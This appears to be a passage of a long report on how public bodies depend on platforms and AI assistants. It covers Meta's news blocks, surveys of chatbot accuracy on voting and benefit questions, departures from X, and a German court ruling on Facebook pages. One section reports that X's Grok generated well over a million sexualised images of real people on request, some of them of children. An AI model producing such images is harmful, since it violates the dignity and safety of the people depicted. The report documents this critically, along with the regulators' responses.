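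In May 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents and testimony from whistleblowers who alleged that Facebook had deliberately made the block too broad to gain leverage over Parliament. The company denied this and said it had meant to exempt government pages but had made a technical error. If the whistleblowers were right, the company used public institutions' dependence as a bargaining tool, which is close to what theorists of conflict of interest fear. Even by the company's account, it launched a national block without checking whether the fire service would be affected. Either way, official pages lost access because of a law about newspapers, and the fire service had no say over that law.

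Meta also blocked news in Canada in August 2023, in response to another law on payments to publishers. GovTech reported that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused the company of putting profit before safety because Facebook users were missing evacuation updates during a severe wildfire, and that Meta stood by its decision. Official pages stayed open this time, so residents could still read a fire department's posts, but they could not share a local newspaper's report about them. The block therefore made it harder for institutions to reach the public through news coverage.

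In early December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms. Within days X closed the Commission's advertising account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the Commission had used a flaw in the advertising tool to make a link look like a video and so increase its reach. The Commission replied that it had used the tools in good faith. The closure had almost no effect on the Commission, because it had bought no advertisements on X since late 2023 and its ordinary account remained open.

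Bier's complaint may have been correct even if the company enforced its rule for a bad reason. The post he objected to announced the fine, so the Commission lost a feature of the company's service after using that service to publicise a penalty against the company. The loss did not stop the Commission from enforcing the law, partly because it did not need the feature to do so.

### Frequency and intent

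These cases cannot be used to calculate how often official accounts lose access. That would require counts of all losses and all official accounts, and journalists supply neither. They cover cases that are funny, frightening or involve someone famous. If the French town whose page Facebook removed had a less amusing name, only the local paper might have covered the story, and the town might have waited longer than 25 days for its page to be restored.

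The same selection distorts the picture of how institutions regain access. Publicity seems to have worked in Bitche, in Australia and for the MTA, but publicity is also how cases become known. Institutions that quietly recovered their accounts within an hour, or that gave up, are missing from the known cases. Researchers could find suspensions by checking a random sample of official accounts every day. Visibility restrictions would be much harder to count, because a restricted account looks normal from outside.

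Intent is also difficult to establish, because a deliberate restriction and a software fault can look identical to followers, and the records that would distinguish them belong to the company. Timing is suggestive at best. X acted against the Commission just after a fine, but also just after the post that Bier objected to. Leaks help, although employees tend to leak the documents that worry them. The most informative evidence would be a record of who changed which setting and when, and a check of whether similar accounts had the same fault.

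Someone who misses an evacuation notice is harmed equally whether the company hid it by mistake or on purpose, but the remedies differ. Better testing and a staffed emergency contact might have spared Bitche most of its 25 days without a page. They would do little against an owner who hid a page deliberately.

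## Tests of AI assistants that stand between citizens and official information

A ranked feed can keep a council's post from residents, but those who see it read the council's own words. An AI assistant replaces those words with its own answer, which may merge several sources and leave out a date or a condition. The council usually can't see the answer, so it doesn't know when to correct it. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites Ofcom figures showing that 75 per cent of online adults in Britain read AI summaries of search results at least sometimes. Many of them never chose to use an assistant, because the search engine puts the summary above the links.

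### How an official deadline gets lost

For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six AI models in June about the deadline for Arizona mail voters to confirm their identity if officials cannot match their signature. Five gave the old deadline, which for federal elections was five business days after the election. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the change moved the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. A voter who believed the five models could have turned up two days late and lost their vote.

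An assistant with web search produces its answer in roughly four steps, and the mistake could arise at any of them:

1. **Retrieve.** The software decides whether to search and fetches pages that match the question. If it doesn't search, the answer rests on training data that may be older than the new law. If the state announced the change only in a scanned document, the search may miss it.
2. **Select.** The software picks the passages to use. Pages with the old deadline may outnumber those with the new one, and some may be official pages that nobody took down.
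3. **Summarise.** The model writes an answer in its own words. "Five calendar days" can become "five days", and a temporary exception can disappear.
4. **Cite.** The software may add links. A reader who follows one to the right page can catch the mistake, but a link to a government site can also make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

The test did not establish which step failed. Nearly all the models got Arizona's deadline wrong, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspect the current rule was hard to find. For Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30 to 83 per cent across models. Arizona could probably help voters by improving its web pages, but Ohio's problem seems to lie more with the models.

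### Voting rules

De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked AI assistants 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. Analysts graded the answers against official sources. They marked a correct answer as incomplete if it left out a step the voter needed.

In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 per cent. Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 per cent. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

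In Spanish the overall share fell to 55 per cent, mostly because answers left more out. Muse Spark managed only 38 per cent.

Government pages made up 60 per cent of the links in these answers. The share of official links did not reliably predict accuracy, as it was 95 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 38 per cent for Gemini, the two best performers. Having no links was a much stronger sign of a poor answer, since only a third of the answers without links were complete.

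Two other tests of voting information found very different error rates. *AI and Elections*, by the US election-protection non-profit States United, checked individual facts against state websites. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a larger test by the company Forum AI.

| Test | Assistants | Size | Answers with wrong or outdated facts |
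|---|---|---|---|
| States United, September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 497 answers, six states | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google AI |
| States United, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 402 answers, three states | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | More than 3,100 questions on all news topics | Nearly 36% of election answers |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | The six models named above | 900 English answers, ten states | 12% |

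Differences in the questions probably explain much of the spread in error rates. States United asked what voters routinely ask, such as when the primary is. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states for their recent changes and disputes, where outdated information does the most damage. Forum AI treated elections as one news topic among several, so its questions probably went well beyond procedure. A voter with an ordinary question should expect an error rate below 12 per cent, but the rate may be higher than that for a voter whose state has just changed its law.

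ChatGPT received its perfect score even though it left out declared candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor, because States United counted those answers as incomplete rather than wrong.

Assistants are better at resisting falsehoods than at explaining procedure. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions built on misleading claims about elections, the models rebutted the claim in 91 per cent of English answers. When NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, the chatbots repeated the stories uncritically less often (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people read them without seeking out an assistant.

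### Benefits, tax and other public services

The largest test of questions about public services is British. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used an AI model to turn pages of GOV.UK into 22,066 questions with reference answers. They then tested eleven models on up to 7,355 of them. Software split each model's answer into separate claims and checked which ones the reference answer supported:

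- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the model's answer
- recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1
- **score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose the reference answer contains eight facts and a model makes ten claims, six of them supported. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. Unsupported claims and missing facts both lower the score.

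ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were much worse. The other models showed the same pattern, though mostly less strongly. Users had little warning of the bad answers, because no model declined to answer more than 1.6 per cent of the questions.

The ranking of the models is less reliable. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, graded the answers and gave itself a higher average score than any version of ChatGPT. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own style. An AI model also wrote the reference answers, although three people checked a sample of 100.

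The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit behind the study, reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a parent that adding an ex-partner to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't. Few people ask these particular models about their benefits, but popular chatbots make mistakes like the Scottish one. For ten weeks in 2026, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many reliable answers, but several models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some also gave outdated figures or policies as current.

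### News and emergencies

Citizens learn of many official decisions through news reports, which AI assistants now summarise. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. The companies have since replaced the models, so this figure applies only to the assistants as they were in 2025.

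Chatbots' choice of sources may take longer to change. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services the audit drew on publish in other languages. Someone who asks in Hindi about a decision by their own government may therefore get an answer based on foreign reports.

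The evidence on emergencies is limited to individual cases. Grok, the assistant built into X, misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. It also wrongly said that a video the Metropolitan Police had shared of a London rally showed a protest from 2020, according to Full Fact. In the second case, Grok contradicted an official account on the platform that account was using. Two mistakes are not enough to calculate an error rate, and tests on voting rules are a poor substitute for tests on emergencies because information about a fire or flood goes out of date much faster.

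David Rau, who works on systems for citing official information, argues in GovLoop's *Why Social Media Breaks Down When AI Becomes the Reader* that social media makes such confusion likely because nothing in a post shows that a later one has replaced it, and software may mistake a resident's reply for an official clarification. The voting test suggests that this is so far a limited problem outside the platforms. Most models hardly ever cited social media when answering practical questions, and none linked to X. Only Muse Spark cited social media more than 1 per cent of the time, mainly Facebook and Instagram, which its maker owns.

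### Fewer visits to official pages, and easier answers

AI summaries probably reduce visits to websites, though the evidence concerns websites in general. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches that produced an AI summary, against 15 per cent of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of searches that produced one. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. To measure the effect on its own websites, a government would have to compare traffic from the same searches before and after summaries appeared.

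States United measured whether assistants pointed voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned it in 39 per cent of answers and Google AI in 56 per cent. In February 2026, partway through the test, Google began replacing many of its election summaries with a list of links, and its figure fell to zero. States United regards this as a loss for voters, but the change may well have sent more people to official pages, even though no text recommended them. The lists contained 9.6 links on average, compared with 3.7 in the summaries, and voters had to open one to learn anything.

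AI assistants can help people who get little from an official page, perhaps because they do not know the name of the benefit they need or give up after three screens of conditions. There is some evidence that people learn from the answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves.

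The British government has tested its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on GOV.UK's guidance. More than 10,000 people tried it in two pilots, and some said it had saved them a phone call, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In a follow-up survey, 73 per cent found it useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, but there were apparently only 45 responses, which makes those shares 33 and 29 people. The respondents had also agreed to test an app, and were not the people who find government websites hardest to use.

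In the voting test, every model gave complete answers less often in Spanish than in English. This further complicates the case for assistants, because Spanish speakers who struggle with official English have the most to gain from asking in Spanish.

### The Grok images and the investigations of X

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. They could ask in a reply to someone's picture, and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around New Year, and Computer Weekly reported that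 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. Some of the images users shared were of children.

In mid-January X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The promise did not cover people in countries without such a law.

Ofcom had already opened a formal investigation into X under Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom explains that it must gather evidence, send X a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before making a final decision. On 26 January, the European Commission announced its own case about whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also widened an older case about X's ranking,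 partly because X planned to have Grok select posts. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for emergency measures because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters.

Both cases have moved more slowly than the images spread. The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for closing a case. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in mid-October, nine months after opening it. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that the same update covered X's handling of hate and terrorist content, and that Ofcom remained concerned about this even though X now responded faster.

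The web page that carries Ofcom's update also links to Ofcom's account on X. Regulators have long posted on platforms they oversee, but until the Grok case, a public body could say that the worst material on a platform came from other users. Grok, the company's own product, made the images, and they appeared in the same stream as official notices. Ofcom's account doesn't show that it is going easy on X, and leaving during the investigation might even give the company grounds to allege bias.

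Most public bodies will never regulate an AI product, so for them, whether to stay on a platform that has one is an ethical and practical question. The Irish Times reported in *Dublin City Council suspends use of X* that Feljin Jose, a Dublin councillor, argued that the city has a "duty of care to its citizens" and should not publish on a platform that actively harms people, especially children. One objection is that Grok works just as well without the council, and that residents who follow the fire brigade on X would lose its posts. Jose's argument is stronger when applied to photographs, because a council that posts pictures from a school sports day supplies material that strangers can alter, although it could solve that problem by no longer posting pictures of children.

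### How institutions are responding

The cheapest response is to make official pages easier for software to read. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to remove outdated pages and documents, give the assistants' search software access to their sites, and regularly ask the assistants the questions voters ask. Rau proposes going further with registries of official statements that record who issued each statement, when, and whether it is still valid. He works in this field and has a stake in the idea, and he offers no test of whether such a registry makes answers more accurate. Arizona's deadline would be a good trial, since the state could publish the rule in such a registry and ask the same models again.

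Institutions can also run assistants themselves. The UK launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, after expert reviewers and automated tools had rated 90 per cent of its answers accurate, up from 76 per cent in the earliest test. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat does better than the usual consumer assistants on questions about government. Restricting an assistant to official pages prevents it from repeating rumours, but it can still misrepresent their content.

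The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who cannot afford a tax adviser, tried the GOV.UK chatbot in the month it launched. The chatbot correctly told a user with £5,000 of bank interest that this alone did not require a tax return. But it also said that giving a house to a sister creates no capital gains tax, when it can. When a user with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, it began with "no" and mentioned only further down that the answer depends on whether their total income is above £35,000. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) puts accuracy on tax below 90 per cent, based on a small sample.

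The assistant's audience is small too. In the weeks after its quiet release in March, 7,800 people used it. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* puts the government app's registered users at 563,000, so that is about 1.4 per cent of them. The assistant works only in the app, which requires a smartphone and a government login, though anyone can still read the guidance on the website. Most people who ask an AI about their benefits will therefore keep asking a commercial one.

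Agreements with AI companies are meant to improve the answers commercial assistants give or to help governments provide their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with Democracy Works, a US non-profit, on election information. De la Fuente and colleagues note that such partnerships focus on big national elections and do less for local ones. At the end of January 2026, the British government announced partnerships with Anthropic and Meta to develop assistants for public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

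GOV.UK Chat runs on Anthropic's Claude models, which it accesses through Amazon. The government chooses the sources, checks the answers and can take the service down, none of which it can do with a chatbot on someone else's platform. It still depends on a supplier, but replacing a supplier is easier than moving users to another platform. The team began with the technology behind ChatGPT and switched to Claude without users having to change services. The Open Data Institute advises governments to avoid long contracts so they remain free to switch, because the best model for the price keeps changing.

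## Institutions that left a platform, and those that stayed

A government can change the model behind its own chatbot without users noticing, but it can't leave X as quietly because its followers stay behind. Each departure is therefore a rough test of how much an institution depended on X. If hardly anyone misses it there, it did not depend much on the platform. More than a hundred universities, agencies and other bodies have left X since 2023, but almost none has published figures on what happened next.

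### Who left, and where they went

The largest departure came on 10 January 2025, when more than 60 German-speaking universities and research institutions announced that they would stop using X. Their joint statement, University of Mainz's *Universities and research institutions leave social network X* (2025), objected to "the algorithmic amplification of right-wing populist content" and to a loss of organic (unpaid) reach. The number soon rose to 128, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *German-speaking science withdraws from X*. The university, which started the campaign, added that staff could make better use of the time they spent on X. Aaj English TV's *Over 60 German universities, research institutions depart from X* reported that the Dutch Research Council and Paris-Saclay University had also left.

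Most of these universities stopped posting but did not set out to delete their accounts. Goethe University Frankfurt (2025) explained that they would leave their accounts "frozen", visible but without new posts, partly to stop others from misusing the names. Düsseldorf, however, wrote that the institutions had "deactivated" their accounts, which on X normally leads to deletion after 30 days, so practice may have varied. Some departures were partial. Heidelberg University's *Universität Heidelberg Discontinues Communication Activities on Central X Account* (2025) covered only the central account, and Goethe merely advised its faculties and researchers to consider whether their own accounts were still useful.

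In Ireland, several public bodies left X after the Grok images in January 2026. Besides those in the table, The Irish Times listed the state training agency Solas, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and Kilkenny County Council. The Attorney General's Office was the first British department to leave, in June (Moon, *At least one UK government department is reportedly done with X*, 2026). The culture department followed two weeks later, according to Holyrood's *Lisa Nandy announces government department will leave X* (2026).

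| Institution | Date | Stated reason | What happened to the account | Where it posts instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Groningen Library | October 2023 | X's commercial interests clashed with its values as a public body | Left X | Mastodon |
| German defence ministry | January 2025 | Factual debate on X had become too difficult | Stopped posting, but may return to answer disinformation | A WhatsApp channel, among others |
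| Sustainable Energy Authority of Ireland (SEAI) | January 2026 | None | Stopped posting | Its website, LinkedIn, Meta's platforms, Bluesky and TikTok |
| Dublin City Council | January 2026 | Harm to people, especially children, according to a councillor behind the proposal | Paused posting, pending a review | Not reported |
| UK Attorney General's Office | June 2026 | Racism and violence | Stopped using X | Not reported |
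| UK culture department | July 2026 | X "favours abuse and misinformation over meaningful debate" | Announced that it would leave | Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn |

Most of these institutions moved to other commercial platforms with ranked feeds. The British culture department replaced X with two services owned by Meta and one owned by Microsoft. Goethe University continued on Instagram, LinkedIn, Facebook and YouTube while it considered Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads. The university argued that facts can still compete on LinkedIn or Instagram, whereas X's owner aims to make them invisible. That may be a good reason to prefer Instagram, but its owner can still change the rules later.

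Using several platforms reduces any single owner's power over an institution. If Meta closed SEAI's pages, the agency would still have LinkedIn, Bluesky, TikTok and its website. The culture department's new arrangement protects it less, because one dispute with Meta could affect two of its three accounts. A few institutions made a cleaner break, including the University of Bayreuth, which replaced X with Bluesky and Mastodon (University of Bayreuth, *Universities and research institutions leave Platform X*, 2025).

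#### A competitor's count of who is still on X

W Social's *Where is Europe talking?* gives the broadest count, covering politicians and other public figures in 44 countries. It lists 3,107 people as on X, 3,149 as previously on X and 3,937 as not on X. If these groups don't overlap, as their sum of about 10,200 suggests, about 30 per cent are on X, and about half of those who have ever used it have left. W Social, a Swedish company building a rival network, introduces the count by claiming that most of these people still use X as their main platform, which its totals don't support.

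The share of people who have left X varies widely by country. In Germany, slightly more of the people counted have left (325) than remain (309). In France 250 have left and 558 remain, and in Britain 220 have left and 518 remain. A politician in London who leaves X therefore loses more contact with colleagues than one in Berlin. But W Social counts individuals, who can leave whenever they like, and a ministry's account may stay open long after the minister has gone.

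### What happened afterwards

The best-documented departure is that of NPR, the American public broadcaster. It stopped posting in April 2023, after Twitter labelled it "state-affiliated media", a term the platform had used for propaganda outlets, and then changed the label to "government-funded". NPR's main account had 8.7 million followers. Six months later, Gabe Bullard reported in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, citing an internal NPR memo, that traffic had dropped by "only a single percentage point" and that Twitter had supplied just under two per cent of it before NPR left (quoted in 512 Pixels).

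NPR lost fewer visits after leaving Twitter than the nearly two per cent that the platform had supplied. Perhaps other people kept posting links to NPR's stories, or growth in visits from other sources hid part of the loss. Either way, the account was bringing few people to the website for its size.

However, web visits are a poor measure of what NPR lost by leaving. According to the memo, as reported in TheWrap's *NPR Lost Only 1% of Its Web Traffic After Leaving X*, users "rarely left the platform". Someone who read an NPR headline on Twitter without clicking never appeared in the traffic figures, so NPR could lose that reader without its traffic changing. This matters more for public institutions than for a broadcaster. When a transport agency posts that a bridge is closed, the post contains everything a driver needs, so losing those readers could be serious even if the agency's web traffic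 didn't fall.

None of the universities, Irish agencies or British departments described above appears to have published a comparison of its reach before and after leaving. The University of Groningen Library did publish a look back after a year, *One year after X*, in which Knauer (2024) wrote that the move had been "met with enthusiasm". That does not account for people who never found the library on Mastodon. Elsewhere, academics who moved to Mastodon early were well connected with one another, but they often struggled to keep up engagement and drifted back to Twitter.

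The reactions an institution got before leaving a platform at least limit how many it could have lost. SEAI left almost 23,000 followers behind, but it had posted only twice in December 2025, and each post drew two likes. It had little left to lose on X. Its departure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an agency that posted every day and got replies.

#### Vacant names and abuse

An institution that deletes its account may free the name for an impostor. Keeping the account but no longer posting reduces this risk, but the platform still controls the name and could give it to someone else. In May 2023, weeks after NPR had stopped posting, Elon Musk asked an NPR reporter by email whether he should reassign its account to another company. He did not do so, and the account still had its followers that autumn. An institution that has stopped posting also can't use its account to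 warn followers about a fake one without posting again.

Nobody seems to have counted the impostors using account names that public institutions abandoned. A researcher could do so with fairly little effort by checking every month what had happened to the 128 accounts on Düsseldorf's list.

There is equally little evidence on whether leaving reduces abuse. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, gave abuse as a reason for leaving, and people who run official accounts have to read the replies. Leaving would presumably spare them the replies on X, but some of the abuse may move to Facebook or to a minister's personal account. To find out, a department would have to log abusive messages on all its channels for some months before and after leaving. None of the departing institutions appears to have done this.

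### Why a simple before-and-after comparison misleads

Even good figures from an institution that left would be hard to interpret, because several things tend to change at once.

Institutions choose whether to leave a platform, and leaving is easiest for those with the least to lose. An energy agency that people consult before insulating a house can do without X, while a train operator has more reason to hesitate. Even if every institution that left X reported no harm, those still on it might be harmed by leaving.

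X was already losing some of its audience. PsyPost's *Scientists say X formerly Twitter has lost its professional edge* describes a study of more than 15,000 academic accounts, which found that they posted much less from November 2022 onwards. Goethe University cited declining reach and interaction among its reasons for leaving. A university that compared its best year on Twitter with its first year on Bluesky would blame its departure for losses that began long before it left.

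Growth elsewhere pushes the other way. Suppose a university's website had 100,000 visits a month before it left X and 104,000 a year later. The departure looks harmless. But suppose visits to a similar university that stayed on X rose from 100,000 to 107,000. A better estimate subtracts one change from the other:

**effect of leaving = change at the institution that left − change at a similar one that stayed**

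In this invented case the effect is 4,000 − 7,000, a loss of 3,000 visits a month. The estimate depends on the assumption that both universities would otherwise have grown equally. It also has to cover all channels, because staff who stop writing for X have more time for Instagram, and any readers they gain there are partly a result of leaving X.

The German departures would suit a comparison between institutions that left and those that stayed unusually well. More than 60 institutions left on the same day, so none could choose a date when its own figures looked best. Many similar institutions stayed at least a few weeks longer. Germany's national election six weeks later complicates the comparison, because it may have changed what people read everywhere.

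A university that leaves a platform alone loses contact with everyone who remains, but if its colleagues, students and local journalists leave too, many of them may turn up on the new platform. *Government bodies need to get off X, now*, an Irish Examiner article by the digital consultant O'Donoghue Velikic, argues that Bluesky and Mastodon have yet to take off partly because leaders, journalists and public bodies still use X. If so, an institution would lose less by leaving with others than by leaving alone, which was a good reason for the universities to coordinate.

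### The case for staying

Governments that stay on X mostly point to its audience. Holyrood reports that British ministers have largely resisted leaving because so many people still use it. The Scottish Government describes X as one of several platforms it uses to "increase public awareness and encourage uptake of key policies". The argument has some merit, since nearly two in five online adults in Britain used X in 2025, and some may see an official post there that they would never have looked for. But the size of a platform's audience doesn't measure an institution's dependence on it. X's audience is also shrinking, at least in Ireland, where the share of internet users on X fell from 44 to 36 per cent between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to figures cited by O'Donoghue Velikic.

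Emergencies are a better reason to stay. In Ireland, the health service, the police and several transport bodies continued to post live updates on X, some of them nowhere else, and public services relied on it again during floods. O'Donoghue Velikic replies that any body able to update its website can publish short, time-stamped notices there. She is right that this would end the need for an X account, and an agency that posts live updates only on X has created its own dependence. But people have to know that the page exists and think of opening it. Dublin's pause included the fire brigade's account, so if the council recorded how many people saw the brigade's warnings before and after, it could show whether emergency warnings reach fewer people without X, which SEAI's departure cannot.

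She also suggests a WhatsApp channel, since almost 90 per cent of Irish internet users have the app. It would reach far more people than X does, but it would also make another public service dependent on Meta, her former employer.

Officials may also need to be where falsehoods spread. The simulation of South Africa's vaccine debate gives this argument some support, because it found that fewer official posts could explain a growing share of anti-vaccine messages. The German defence ministry stopped its routine posts on X but kept the option of answering disinformation campaigns there. However, a ministry that has been silent for a year may have few active followers left when it needs them.

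#### Neutrality

A public institution serves people of all political views, and leaving a platform can look like rejecting those who remain. The risk depends a good deal on how it leaves. SEAI referred its followers to its website and declined to discuss the decision. The German universities presented their departure as opposition to "anti-democratic forces" and complained specifically about right-wing populist content. They may have been right about the algorithm, but a taxpayer who votes for a right-wing party could reasonably wonder whether the universities objected to the platform or to its users.

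Some critics of leaving X come from the group that left. In Times Higher Education's *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?*, the commentator De Grunwald, who counts herself among left-leaning academics and HR professionals, says that their retreat only added "more sound-proofing to our echo chamber". This is a fair warning to scholars who used X to argue with opponents, but it applies less to a university account that announces open days, because few people ever visited such an account for debate.

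Others fear that departures prepare the way for censorship. Price (2026), in *Lisa Nandy has set a terrible precedent by flouncing off Twitter*, warns of a government leaving a platform, then policing it, and finally banning it. In Britain, however, Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January, five months before the first department left. Still, when ministers publicly call a platform unhealthy for democracy, a later decision against it is less likely to look impartial, even if an independent regulator makes it.

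#### Posting without paying

Several governments have stayed on Twitter but stopped paying to advertise there. The British government ended all paid advertising on the platform in April 2023, but its departments kept posting for free. The Scottish Government has not paid for advertising there since March 2023. Ireland's justice department and the department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister, also stopped paying for it in 2023.

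An advertisement gives the company public money and may appear beside any kind of content. A free post doesn't pay the company directly, although it gives users a reason to stay. The advertising halt therefore removes the most obvious form of support, and a department can reverse it without rebuilding its following. But without paid posts, departments may miss people who don't follow their accounts, who may include those who most need to hear about a new benefit. There seems to be no public British assessment of how many such people the government has missed since 2023. One would be useful, because the halt has lasted longer than any of the British departures and affects every department.

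### When a regulator orders a page to close

All these institutions decided for themselves whether to leave, but Germany's Federal Press Office, which handles the government's public relations, had to fight in court to stay on Facebook. In February 2023 Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), gave it four weeks to stop running the government's page (BfDI, *Bescheid Facebook Fanpage*, 2023). His objection concerned visitors' privacy, not ranking or Meta's politics.

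Kelber relied on a 2018 ruling of the European Court of Justice about a business academy in northern Germany. The court held that the academy shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data. By opening a page, the academy brought people to Facebook, which placed tracking cookies on their devices. Facebook then gave the academy visitor statistics, for which the academy could set filters. German regulators concluded that anyone running a page had to show that the data processing was lawful, which was almost impossible because Facebook did not disclose enough about it. In 2022 they decided to act against public bodies first, since these are supposed to set an example.

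The press office and Meta both sued. heise online's *VG Cologne* reported that the page stayed up in the meantime. German law doesn't allow the commissioner to enforce an order against a public authority while the authority contests it in court, a privilege private companies lack.

On 17 July 2025 the administrative court in Cologne annulled the order. DFN (2025), the German research network, explains the reasoning in its legal newsletter:

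- Sharing responsibility under data protection law requires deciding jointly on both the purposes and the means of processing. Making the processing possible by running a page is not enough.
- The press office had no say over Meta's cookies, tracking or analysis. At its request, Meta had switched off the visitor statistics in April 2022, and the office had never been able to set filters for them.
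- Under the separate German law on cookies, the duty to get users' consent falls on whoever actually controls access to their devices. Here that was Meta alone.

The judgment is in tension with the argument about arbitrary power. Republican theorists would see the press office's lack of influence over Meta as the problem, but the court allowed the office to stay because of it. On this reasoning, an institution that negotiated more control over how Facebook handles its visitors' data might take on more legal responsibility for it, which gives institutions a reason not to ask for that control.

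The ruling is less reassuring for universities. DFN points out that many of them have never had their visitor statistics switched off, and the judgment does not settle whether they must do so. DFN adds that if the press office had lost, universities could hardly have kept their pages, because they lack its special duty to inform the public.

The current commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, appealed to the higher administrative court in Münster. In BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025), she said that she did not want to punish authorities for using social media and published guidance on how they could do so lawfully. Her report to parliament, BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), adds that citizens must be able to trust that the platforms the state uses will not misuse their data. She says public bodies can use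 social media without fear of action from her office until a legislator or a court settles the matter for good. The Cologne judgment remains the latest known ruling.

A similar dispute is before a court in Dresden. Saxony's data protection authority, SDTB, objected that the Facebook page of the state chancellery (Sächsische Staatskanzlei) fed visitors' data into advertising profiles without a sufficient legal basis. The chancellery responded that fast and comprehensive information is essential in a crisis and that Facebook is part of providing it. It also asked for a single nationwide rule. Both sides have a point. Residents should not have to accept unlawful tracking to read about a flood on Facebook, but closing the page would not by itself give them another way to receive warnings.

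If the Münster court reinstates the order, the closure of the government's page could provide better evidence about the effects of leaving a platform than any of the voluntary departures from X. The press office wants to keep the page and presumably thinks it would lose readers by closing it, so this would not be an easy departure. Learning from it would require someone to start measuring, before the page closes, who relies on it.

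## Proposals to regulate platforms as utilities, and the law they meet

Germany's Federal Press Office fought to keep a page on a service whose terms it cannot change. Some scholars, judges and legislators want the law to change such terms by treating the largest platforms as public utilities. Water, electricity and telephone companies often have private shareholders but owe the public duties that most businesses do not. Most of these proponents were thinking of citizens, politicians or rival businesses, so it is not immediately clear what a council or a ministry would gain.

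### What a utility owes its customers

Utility regulation usually has four parts, each of which matches a loss that official accounts have suffered or alleged.

| Part | What it requires of a telephone company | Loss it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Connect anyone who asks and pays | Suspension, as when Facebook took down Bitche's page |
| Non-discrimination | Treat similar customers alike | A visibility restriction on one account but not its rivals, as Lula's campaign alleged |
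| Fair terms | Charge reasonable prices and announce changes | Sudden API charges, such as those Twitter put to New York's transit authority |
| Oversight of operations | Repair faults on time and open its records to a regulator | Faults that drag on while only the company can see the cause |

The first two parts are much older than telephones. A common carrier is a business that must by law serve everyone on equal terms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reprints much of a judgment that traces the idea from a 1348 case about a ferryman to innkeepers, railways and the telegraph.

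The table has no row for ordinary ranking. A telephone company either connects a call or fails to, and no caller comes thirtieth.

### Why a duty to carry a post does not secure its reach

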